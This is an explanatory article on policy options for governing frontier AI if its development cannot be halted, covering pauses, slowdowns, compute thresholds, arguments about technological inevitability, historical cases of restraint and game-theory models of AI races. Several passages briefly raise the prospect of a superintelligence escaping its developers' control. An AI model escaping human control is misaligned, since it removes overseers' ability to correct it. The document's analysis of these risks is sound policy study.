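# Policy options for governing advanced AI if its development cannot be halted

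## What halting AI development would mean, and what it means to say it cannot be done

The governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) covers the laws, international agreements and company practices that determine who may build and use the most capable AI systems, and on what terms. Much of the debate depends on the inevitability premise, the claim that advanced AI will arrive whatever governments do, so policy can only shape it. People who accept this premise tend to work on audits, liability or defences against misuse, while people who reject it ask for a ban, a pause or a treaty. In 2026 the debate spread within the AI industry, with two public statements about the pace of development, neither of which called for a stop. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for controlling the speed of AI development.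 In September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, as *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported.

### What there is to stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. One model close to that frontier is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. These parameters, or weights, are numbers, and the model is little more than a list of them plus the code that combines them with a user's input.

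Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it computes with. The developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Later rounds reward the model for good answers. Inference is running the finished model. When someone types a question into Moonshot's website, the chips do a tiny amount of arithmetic compared with training, and the weights don't change.

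Moonshot also promised to publish the full weights, and *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese test of AI agents, lists K3 among its open-weight models, with a download page. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify such a model, which limits a government's ability to withdraw it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says one of them, Fable 5, had been on sale for days. Anthropic could disable the models because it held the weights, but Moonshot cannot disable copies of K3 on other people's machines. Disabling a model also ends only its inference, so halting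 development would require stopping the training of the next one.

Rule-makers therefore need to specify which training runs a rule covers. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so many proposals use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers, and a common threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A single chip doing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, while 20,000 such chips would need two months.

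A fixed compute threshold can catch more and more ordinary models over time and still miss an efficient one that is more dangerous. According to the research group Epoch AI, the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, the group expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Developers are also learning to get more from each operation. US export controls kept the most advanced chips from Chinese developers, and Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot, said that this "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, 2026).

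### Ban, pause, slowdown, capability limit

A halt is an enforced stop to building more capable AI models, for a set time or indefinitely. In public debate, people use "halt", "pause" and "moratorium" for proposals that differ widely in what they require and who would have to comply.

A permanent ban is the most demanding kind of halt because it would have to bind everyone who could ever train a more capable model, including states and companies that today lack the chips, the money or the interest. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, on the grounds that lesser measures would not reduce the risk of extinction to an acceptable level.

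A pause ends either on a set date or when a condition is met. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) advocate a conditional pause, which they call a "Halt". It is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers have justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher think reaching that confidence could take decades. They distinguish the Halt from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop on demand. A government could want that capacity without wanting to use it.

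Who has to join a pause depends on how long it lasts. A pause of a few months need bind only the developers at or near the frontier, since nobody else could catch up in that time. Over decades, a pause comes to resemble a ban. Even a short pause demands a lot. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, each able to check that the others had stopped, with rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides.

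A slowdown reduces the pace of frontier development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Developers would take the time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In his plan, Anthropic first admits evaluators to its offices on its own, then companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and finally democratic governments try to bring in authoritarian ones. Unlike a halt, a slowdown can begin with one developer, because the first to join loses some time but keeps its place in the field, at least for a while.

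The remaining option, a capability limit, forbids one kind of model and leaves the rest alone. The usual target is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. (The Trump administration confusingly uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI.) Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* describes a demand that a coalition of scientists, policymakers and faith leaders made in late 2025. They wanted no one to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Only the few developers near the limit would have to change course, and a hospital running K3 would be unaffected. The difficulty is predicting which training runs would exceed the limit, which leads back to compute thresholds and their drift.

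### Four claims in one sentence

In January 2026, eight months before asking for a slowdown, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He allowed for a "slight moderation" at most. He made four claims in the same paragraph. The first is that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, if not before. The second is that if one company does not build it, others will, nearly as fast. The third is that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, and he could not see how to persuade them to do the same. The fourth is that no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists.

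*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) defends a strong form of the claim that someone will build advanced AI eventually. The paper argues that technologies appear in roughly the same order whatever people choose, so bans "only delay the inevitable". (This is Matthew Barnett of the start-up Mechanize, not Scher's co-author Peter Barnett.) *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) objects that "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, in which almost anything will happen, and that what must happen some day need not happen now. Borretti asks anyone making the claim to give a number of years. The request is fair, because without a number the claim is compatible with a fifty-year halt, which would satisfy most people who want a halt.

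The claim that no single company or state can stop development is much more modest and better supported. Favaro and Clark write that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reaches the same conclusion. The June order against Anthropic is also consistent with this, since the company noted that users could reproduce the weakness behind the order in rival systems.

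Some people may accept that states could halt AI development together and still predict that they will not. This is a political forecast, so elections, accidents and changes of mind could all affect whether it comes true. It can also be self-fulfilling, because governments that expect no agreement have little reason to open talks.

The last claim is that a halt would fail even if states agreed to one, because nobody could enforce it. This claim depends on how well the parties can verify, or check, that others are keeping to the agreement. Favaro and Clark consider training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos", though they do not think verification is impossible in principle. Better monitoring would weaken this claim even if politicians' positions did not change.

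Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others, as K3 shows. Moonshot built a model near the frontier while the United States was withholding the best chips. That is strong evidence that the United States cannot stop frontier development alone, although Zhang also said that the company did not have "the luxury to simply scale up compute", so the controls did constrain it. But K3 is no evidence about what the United States and China could do together, because no agreement required China to prevent it. Nor does it show that a forbidden training run would escape detection, because Moonshot announced the model and released it for download, so no inspector had to find it.

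### Regulating use and regulating development

Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, gives the fullest recent statement of the view that policy should assume AI development cannot be halted. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) begins by distinguishing the use of AI from its development. Governments already regulate its use within their countries, in areas such as hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and policing. Development is the research and large-scale training that produce more capable models. Koonin objects that people use the feasibility of regulating use to make regulating development look feasible.

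Three constraints, in his account, bind any attempt to restrain development:

- Verification: training an AI model leaves no physical signature comparable to that of a uranium enrichment plant, so inspectors have little to inspect.
- Self-interest: states keep agreements that cost them little and defect from those that cost them much, and AI promises military as well as economic power.
- Beneficial applications: too many people, from oncologists to farmers, stand to gain from AI for any government to sustain restraint.

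Koonin concludes that policy should shape AI development rather than try to prevent it. He would have frontier developers in the United States keep detailed safety records that a government body can inspect, but he rejects requiring approval before a model's release. He would spend public money on defences and on interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model has learned and how it will behave. He wants the United States to stay at the frontier and wants international agreements only on narrow dangers, such as AI-designed biological weapons.

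The paper's verification constraint supports the claim that a halt would be unenforceable, and the other two constraints support the forecast that states will not agree to a halt or keep to one. The paper makes little use of another of the four claims, that advanced AI will eventually arrive. Its case for American leadership starts from the premise that AI is coming "regardless of what any single jurisdiction does". That premise is not enough, because states could still stop together, so Koonin has to rule out a joint halt on other grounds. Not everyone at Hoover thinks he can rule it out. He notes that a companion paper by the historian Niall Ferguson argues for a détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control.

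The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that rules on the use of AI can also burden developers, since customers who face high compliance costs buy less AI. Still, the distinction between regulating use and regulating development matters for a model like K3. American law had little influence over how Moonshot trained it, but an American bank that uses it to screen loan applicants must follow American lending law.

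### "Cannot" and "should not"

Some people who say that nobody can halt AI also think that nobody should, but the two claims need different arguments. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in one section of their essay that full automation of work is inevitable, and in another that it is desirable because it would bring cures and abundance. The essay ends with a recruitment notice inviting engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". If engineers can bring the date forward, people can influence when full automation arrives, which is most of what an advocate of a pause needs to show.

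Amodei's view of the first proposals for a pause, in 2023, was also a "should not". He writes that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so the extra time would have had no good use. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Favaro and Clark think slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, but doubt that the means exist yet. Someone who wants a halt but thinks it impossible today has good reason to fund the inspection tools that might make it possible later, unlike someone who thinks a halt undesirable.

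If development continues, these instruments remain:

- use-based regulation: rules that attach to what people use an AI system for, whatever its capability and however its developer built it;
- licensing, which forbids an activity such as training or releasing a model until a public authority permits it;
- liability for harm, including strict liability, which applies whether or not the responsible party was careless, and which deters less when that party is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award;
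- disclosure duties, outside audits and voluntary commitments;
- defences against misuse, which governments and companies can build during the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability;
- export controls on chips, and agreements between states on narrow dangers;
- measures that keep a later halt possible, such as the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher describe.

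## Whether useful technologies always get built

Part of the case for the inevitability premise is that people have never managed to forgo a very useful technology for long, so they are unlikely to start with AI. Barnett and colleagues, whose start-up Mechanize aims to automate the whole economy, argued this in October 2025. They begin with simultaneous inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science, and that it was discoveries made only once that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the pattern in AI too. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4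 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated their fields, laid out cities on grids, used money and the number zero, and ran bureaucracies to collect taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so they think technologies are developed in a roughly fixed order.

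People have, however, held back some technologies. Many countries restrict nuclear power, but they can burn coal or gas instead. Almost nobody tries to clone humans, but cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country an edge, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. On this account, restraint failed where the technology had no substitute. Several states built nuclear weapons, and US controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s as the software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They expect AI to meet this test, because machines could in principle do any task and a country without them would soon fall far behind.

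### What simultaneous invention shows

If Hall had given up chemistry in 1885, Héroult would still have found the aluminium process. By the same reasoning, a researcher who resigns from an AI company, or a company that stops on its own, barely delays the next model. The aluminium and telephone cases are good evidence that no single developer can stop AI development.

These examples are poor evidence about prohibitions. A ban restricts access to things every inventor needs, such as money, equipment and customers. No government was trying to keep these from Hall, Héroult, Bell or Gray, so the examples can't show how often inventors succeed when the law prohibits their work. A list of inventions also leaves out the ones nobody finished.

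Technologies are not always developed soon after they become possible. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. GPT-4 came soon after the necessary computing power partly because people chose to spend heavily on it. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, lists earlier choices. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret would probably have been more profitable. OpenAI started as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. Drago thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer. The size of the effect is a guess, but if choices can speed up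 a technology, they can presumably also delay it.

Drago also questions whether isolated societies converge. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, even though the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that people could have pushed one, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. A determinist can answer that Mexico has wheels now, though they came from Europe and took centuries to arrive. Societies do seem to converge over a long enough period, which supports the claim that advanced AI will arrive eventually but is little help in predicting when.

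### Judging the advantage in advance

The rule about overwhelming advantages is only useful if someone can apply it before the outcome is known. Drago thinks nobody can, because a determinist can wait to see whether people build a technology and then say whether its advantage was overwhelming. This is a little unfair, since Barnett and colleagues name two signs that people can estimate beforehand, a lack of substitutes and quick benefits. But they give no threshold for either.

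Human cloning now looks like an easy technology to give up, but that judgment relies on hindsight. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, attributes the success of the bans to very low demand, whereas enthusiasts at the time expected plenty. Dave Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* (2024) collects their predictions from the magazine Wired. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed wrote there that cloning was inevitable and that "there's no way you can stop science". A cover story in February 2001 said that someone would clone a human within twelve months, citing rich customers and an emerging industry to serve them. Anyone applying Mechanize's test in 2001 with that information could easily have classed cloning as unstoppable.

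AI also raises the question of who would benefit. Grace argues that if a superintelligence would probably destroy the people who made it, no one has an economic incentive to build it, although someone might still do so by mistake. Borretti similarly doubts that humans would live to enjoy the economic growth that superintelligence could bring. The rule therefore applies to superintelligence only if its developers can keep control of it, and the history of aluminium has no bearing on whether they can. However, the objection does not apply to the models built before superintelligence. Each one is useful and profitable to its maker, and the profits help pay for the next.

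### How often states have given up weapons

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected cases of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. His summary of the work, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", a Soviet forerunner of the internet and weather control as practised in the Vietnam War. He argues that restraint was more common than it looks, because people remember the weapons that states built, while the unbuilt ones get little attention. If a state drops a project because of its risks, people later assume it would never have worked.

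Maas's longer list holds about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more analysis. Some have rival explanations. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol engines, for instance, but weak batteries would also explain it. He also accepts that cost, doubts about feasibility and bureaucratic infighting account for many cases, and finds genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few. Those few matter most for AI, because hardly anyone now expects it to fail for lack of promise.

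Nuclear weapons are the closest match in military importance. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. Nine have them today. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Most ended without a bomb. Sweden and Switzerland both once wanted one. States mostly gave up their programmes voluntarily, though under a treaty and considerable pressure from the great powers. Sandberg observes that the basic science proved impossible to keep secret, but governments could control the raw materials and key components.

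These abandoned programmes are hard to reconcile with Mechanize's rule. If the bomb offers an overwhelming advantage, many governments turned one down. A determinist could say that Sweden and Switzerland had less need of their own bomb while American weapons deterred the Soviet Union. That is plausible, but it means the American government supplied a substitute for a national bomb, so policy can affect whether the rule applies.

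On the other hand, nobody prevented the first atomic bomb, which the United States built in 1945. Its proposal the next year to put atomic energy under international control, the Baruch Plan, failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports one common explanation, that a plan which locks in one country's technological lead will not look fair to its rivals. Non-proliferation has since limited how many states have nuclear weapons. If it worked equally well for superintelligence, a few governments would still have it. That would reduce some dangers, such as terrorism, but would not address the fear that the first superintelligence will escape control.

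The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. Sandberg thinks the taboo against these weapons still reduces proliferation, at least for now. The comparison with AI is weak, because germs are hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them. Grace lists biological weapons among the technologies that people have held back, but concedes that they may simply not be useful. The Soviet programme does show that a great power may cheat on a ban if nobody can check its compliance, even when the weapon is of doubtful value.

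### Restraint in biology

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The following year a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules, which still prohibited certain experiments. In 1982 US regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. The moratorium briefly delayed a very valuable technology, and the scientists who imposed it stood to gain from continuing the work. It is the best precedent for a pause that ends when a condition is met. But the field was small and young, and no company depended on selling its results.

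Human cloning faced both bans and a lack of interest. The researchers who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 needed 277 attempts. After the announcement, President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning, and many other countries banned it. The forecasters in Wired expected a rogue laboratory to clone a human anyway. According to Karpf, none did because a whole team would have had to deceive its university's ethics board for years, and every member would have risked their career on an experiment likely to fail. His explanation applies to any technology that needs a large organisation and open funding. However, cloning did not promise anyone an advantage close to the one AI promises.

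Editing the genes of human embryos is harder for determinists to dismiss, because the changes pass to later generations and could in theory make a country's people healthier or more able. Grace calls genetic manipulation of humans economically valuable and notes that countries have barely pursued it, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke his country's ban and announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. China sent him to prison, although many Westerners had expected the country to ignore such scruples. But the benefits of editing embryos would take decades to appear, so the case fits Mechanize's exception for slow advantages.

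### Forgoing trillions of dollars

The research group AI Impacts has looked for civilian technologies with a larger and quicker payoff. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others, or for ethical reasons. Jeffrey Heninger studied three of them, and a colleague drew out the lessons in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

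- Geoengineering, here the cooling of the climate by reflecting sunlight, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. No general ban exists. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has stopped even small experiments.
- Nuclear power faces bans in some countries, such as Italy, and costly rules in others. Safety oversight has made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. The loss in some countries runs to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
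- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, which would have been worth billions or trillions of dollars. Ethics boards rarely allow them.

The trillion-dollar figures are far above the roughly $100 billion a year going into AI when AI Impacts made the comparison in 2023, though the losses from nuclear power are smaller than that. Such cases undermine the idea that a technology always gets built if its benefit is big enough. But a benefit is an incentive only if it goes to somebody in particular, and AI Impacts regards this as the main reason to doubt the cases. Cleaner air from nuclear plants benefits everyone a little, and Pfizer might have earned no more by finishing its vaccine a month early, whereas an AI company can charge for a new model on the day it comes out.

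During the covid pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. According to Heninger in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. Going first therefore gained them little. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants the leading AI countries to slow down, but a vaccine race lasts months, and China is much closer to the frontier in AI than it was in medical research.

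### How AI compares

Sandberg generalises from successes and failures like these that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved.

AI scores badly on demand, which is enormous, and on authority, since at least two governments would have to act. It scores much better on facilities. Borretti stresses that few organisations can push the frontier forward, because doing so costs hundreds of billions of dollars. He writes that only the United States and China are in the race, whereas even North Korea managed to build a nuclear bomb. He counts two frontier companies, both in the same city. That count is too low, because it leaves out Google, and Moonshot's K3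 is not far behind. But even with four or five companies, AI would be far more concentrated than encryption ever was.

The encryption precedent applies to open-weight models such as K3, which anyone can copy. Training the next frontier model is more like enriching uranium, because both require scarce equipment and a great deal of money. As training becomes more efficient, the comparison with encryption will fit future models better.

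Maas names three features that helped states restrain themselves in the past and that AI lacks or has only weakly: a long development period with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime, control of the whole project by a single institution, and public aversion. He concludes that the record justifies less pessimism about restraint, but not much optimism about AI. This seems right, because the strongest precedents concern technologies that were dangerous and hard to profit from, while advanced AI may be dangerous but is already very profitable to sell.

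### How claims of inevitability are built

This mixed historical record cannot fully explain the confidence that AI is inevitable. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace that confidence to a tradition of extrapolating trends. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration based on the growth of coal production, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared a technological "singularity" inevitable, though he conceded that nobody could yet predict how it would happen. Ten years later he gave three reasons: technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines will design better ones, and people will do anything to reach the singularity first.

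The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered the objection that every technology eventually levels off by arguing that a new one takes over each time, so the overall curve keeps rising. He extended this curve back to the Big Bang. Fisher and Severini distinguish such strong claims from weak ones like that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2009 called superhuman intelligence likely if it is feasible and current trends continue. They also attribute the strong version to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has called the coming transformation "unstoppable", and to Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. Suleyman sometimes attributes the trend to incentives, such as demand and falling costs, and sometimes treats growth as a property of technology itself. The difference matters because governments can change incentives.

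Much of Fisher and Severini's paper concerns sceptics who doubted that AI would transform society. AI's progress since then has weakened their case, but the criticism of inevitability does not depend on it. Past trends reflect progress made while people were putting in more and more effort, and a halt would withdraw that effort. The paper cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a steady pace takes ever more money and people. Unless AI soon does most of the research itself, progress that needs so much support is not obviously hard to interrupt.

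Believing that someone will inevitably build transformative AI also gives people a reason to build it first. Fisher and Severini point out that this adds to the pressure that seemed to make it inevitable. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in his newsletter Obsolete, quotes Altman as saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", a paraphrase of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Lovely answers that technology results from deliberate choices, and that people have shaped the forces behind those choices before. The examples from biology support his view, though they are easier cases than AI. *Water Above the Ocean* agrees with Mechanize that technology drives history, but finds this worrying because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work may not treat them well.

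### What a delay is worth

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can sometimes delay a technology. They deny only that people can permanently forgo a transformative one, and none of these cases refutes that claim. People have refrained from cloning humans for one generation, the biologists' moratorium lasted less than a year, and Sandberg notes that none of the bans he reviewed was watertight.

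A delay can matter without being permanent. Grace complains that people treat any pause that cannot last forever as if it lasted no time at all. In one of her examples, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. That delay mattered even though a vaccine could still come later.

Whether delaying AI is worthwhile depends on what people do with the extra time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, starts from the fact that safety research takes time. If developers need two years to learn how to control the next generation of models but have only six months because of competition, an eighteen-month delay could determine whether they learn in time. If they would learn nothing from the delay,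 it would only postpone the benefits of AI.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) formally models the trade-off between developing a technology further and waiting. Society learns about the technology either way. Development is risky because nobody can undo it, but waiting delays benefits that people want soon. Holding back now preserves the option to stop later if people learn in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous. This option is more valuable when people can learn more without building the next model. In hindsight, *Technology Speed Limits* judges the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on large AI experiments premature, because the stronger models that followed caused no significant harm and taught researchers a great deal. Amodei's change of mind between 2023 and 2026 follows the same logic.

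Delaying AI development has drawbacks besides lost benefits. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing a delay internationally would concentrate power over AI, and that a badly designed delay would give authoritarian states the lead. Progress can also build up during a pause and then reach an unprepared society all at once.

A delay can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg takes seriously Bostrom's conjecture that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability unless research effectively ceases, but he thinks the order isn't fixed. He writes that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, which would have spared the Americas massive pandemics. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. For AI, the equivalent would be to develop defences and methods of control before the models that make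 them necessary. A company or country acting alone can do this only while its lead lasts.

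## Competition between companies and between states

A developer with a lead can use it to work on safety, but doing so lets rivals catch up. A company or a state may therefore keep developing AI even though it wants everyone to stop, because it controls only its own choice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described America's leading AI companies in this position. They increasingly agreed that they might soon have to slow down, but none could risk doing so alone.

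Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. The incentives are similar in both, but the remedies differ because no authority can bind both governments the way a government can bind every company on its territory by law.

### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, offers two simple models of such a race. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in each cell below are invented and show how good the outcome is, first for A and then for B.

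| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two companies or states, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause, and both face the same payoffs. If B pauses, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 point by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for each side whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each, when both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make pausing the better choice for each side, whatever the other did.

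The second table differs only in the value of winning alone, which is 2 instead of 4 because the winner might lose control of what it has built.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to pause if B pauses, but still does best to race if B races. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one where both pause and one where both race.

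A's choice now depends on p, the probability it assigns to B pausing. Pausing gives A an average of 3p, and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so pausing is better when p is above one half. At 60 per cent, pausing is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, while at 40 per cent pausing is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4.

In an assurance game, the belief that a race is inevitable is self-fulfilling. If A's leaders are certain that nobody can stop AI, p is 0 and they race. B's leaders expect this and race too, although both sides wanted to pause and neither would have cheated. Amodei made a similar point in January 2026 when he wrote that thinking doom inevitable is "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". In the prisoner's dilemma the belief makes no difference, because racing is better by one point at every value of p.

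### How dangerous each side thinks winning is

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game because winning would be dangerous for the winner, and that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when their survival is at stake. If so, a treaty would mainly serve to assure each side that the other has stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) leaves the question more open. It models two states for which the disadvantages of winning can outweigh the benefits, and examines when a moratorium would be in each state's own interest.

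Companies can also choose a speed between a full race and a stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed. In the model, the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is past a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, and firms that both start at the threshold cannot keep pacing together permanently. At intermediate hazard, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the second table. Patience and faster safety research favour pacing, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

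Racing can increase the danger from AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) builds on a model by Carlsmith in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays within the range that developers know how to handle. Safety research extends this range. When developers race, they spend less time at each level of capability, so they have done less safety research by the time they reach the next one.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on each side's opinion of the danger. If A's leaders fear losing control and B's leaders think the fear is exaggerated, A's payoffs come from the second table and B's from the first. B then races whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race as well. One side's complacency is enough to prevent a pause, so persuading a rival government that the danger is real may do as much good as any treaty clause.

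### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much caution a leading team can take and still win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI without any precautions. It chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is also its probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins.

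A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity between the teams. At enmity 0, a team does not mind which team wins safely, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In a model of two teams that know each other's capability, L is the leader's lead in capability, s is the leader's safety level, and e is the enmity between the teams.

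- If the rival lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s.
- To win instead, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − L. Its expected payoff is then about s − L.
- The rival therefore overtakes if s − L is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s greater than L/e.

The leader wants as much safety as possible without provoking the rival to overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of L/e, or 1 if L/e is larger than 1.

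In this model, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster even though both teams fully understand the danger. The rival is then indifferent between waiting, which is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and overtaking, which is also worth 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level of 0.4, which would be worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by waiting.

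In the formula, the race becomes safer when the lead grows or the enmity falls. Raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety to 0.8, and so does halving the enmity to 0.25. The effect of the lead supports policies that keep one country or company well ahead. The effect of enmity supports sharing the gains, for instance through a windfall clause, in which companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. These policies can conflict, because a country that works hard to hold its rival back probably also increases the enmity.

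Adding competitors tends to narrow the gap between the best two teams. If capabilities fall at random along a range, the average gap is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The least cautious programme could determine the outcome for everyone. However, few of the 72 can have been close to the frontier, and when capabilities are known, only the gap between first and second matters.

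The model makes some strong assumptions. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot revise it during the race. The winner takes everything, and one unit of safety always costs one unit of speed. The teams cannot make binding agreements, and no one can decline to build the technology. The model is useful for showing how competition erodes caution, but its percentages are not estimates of real risk.

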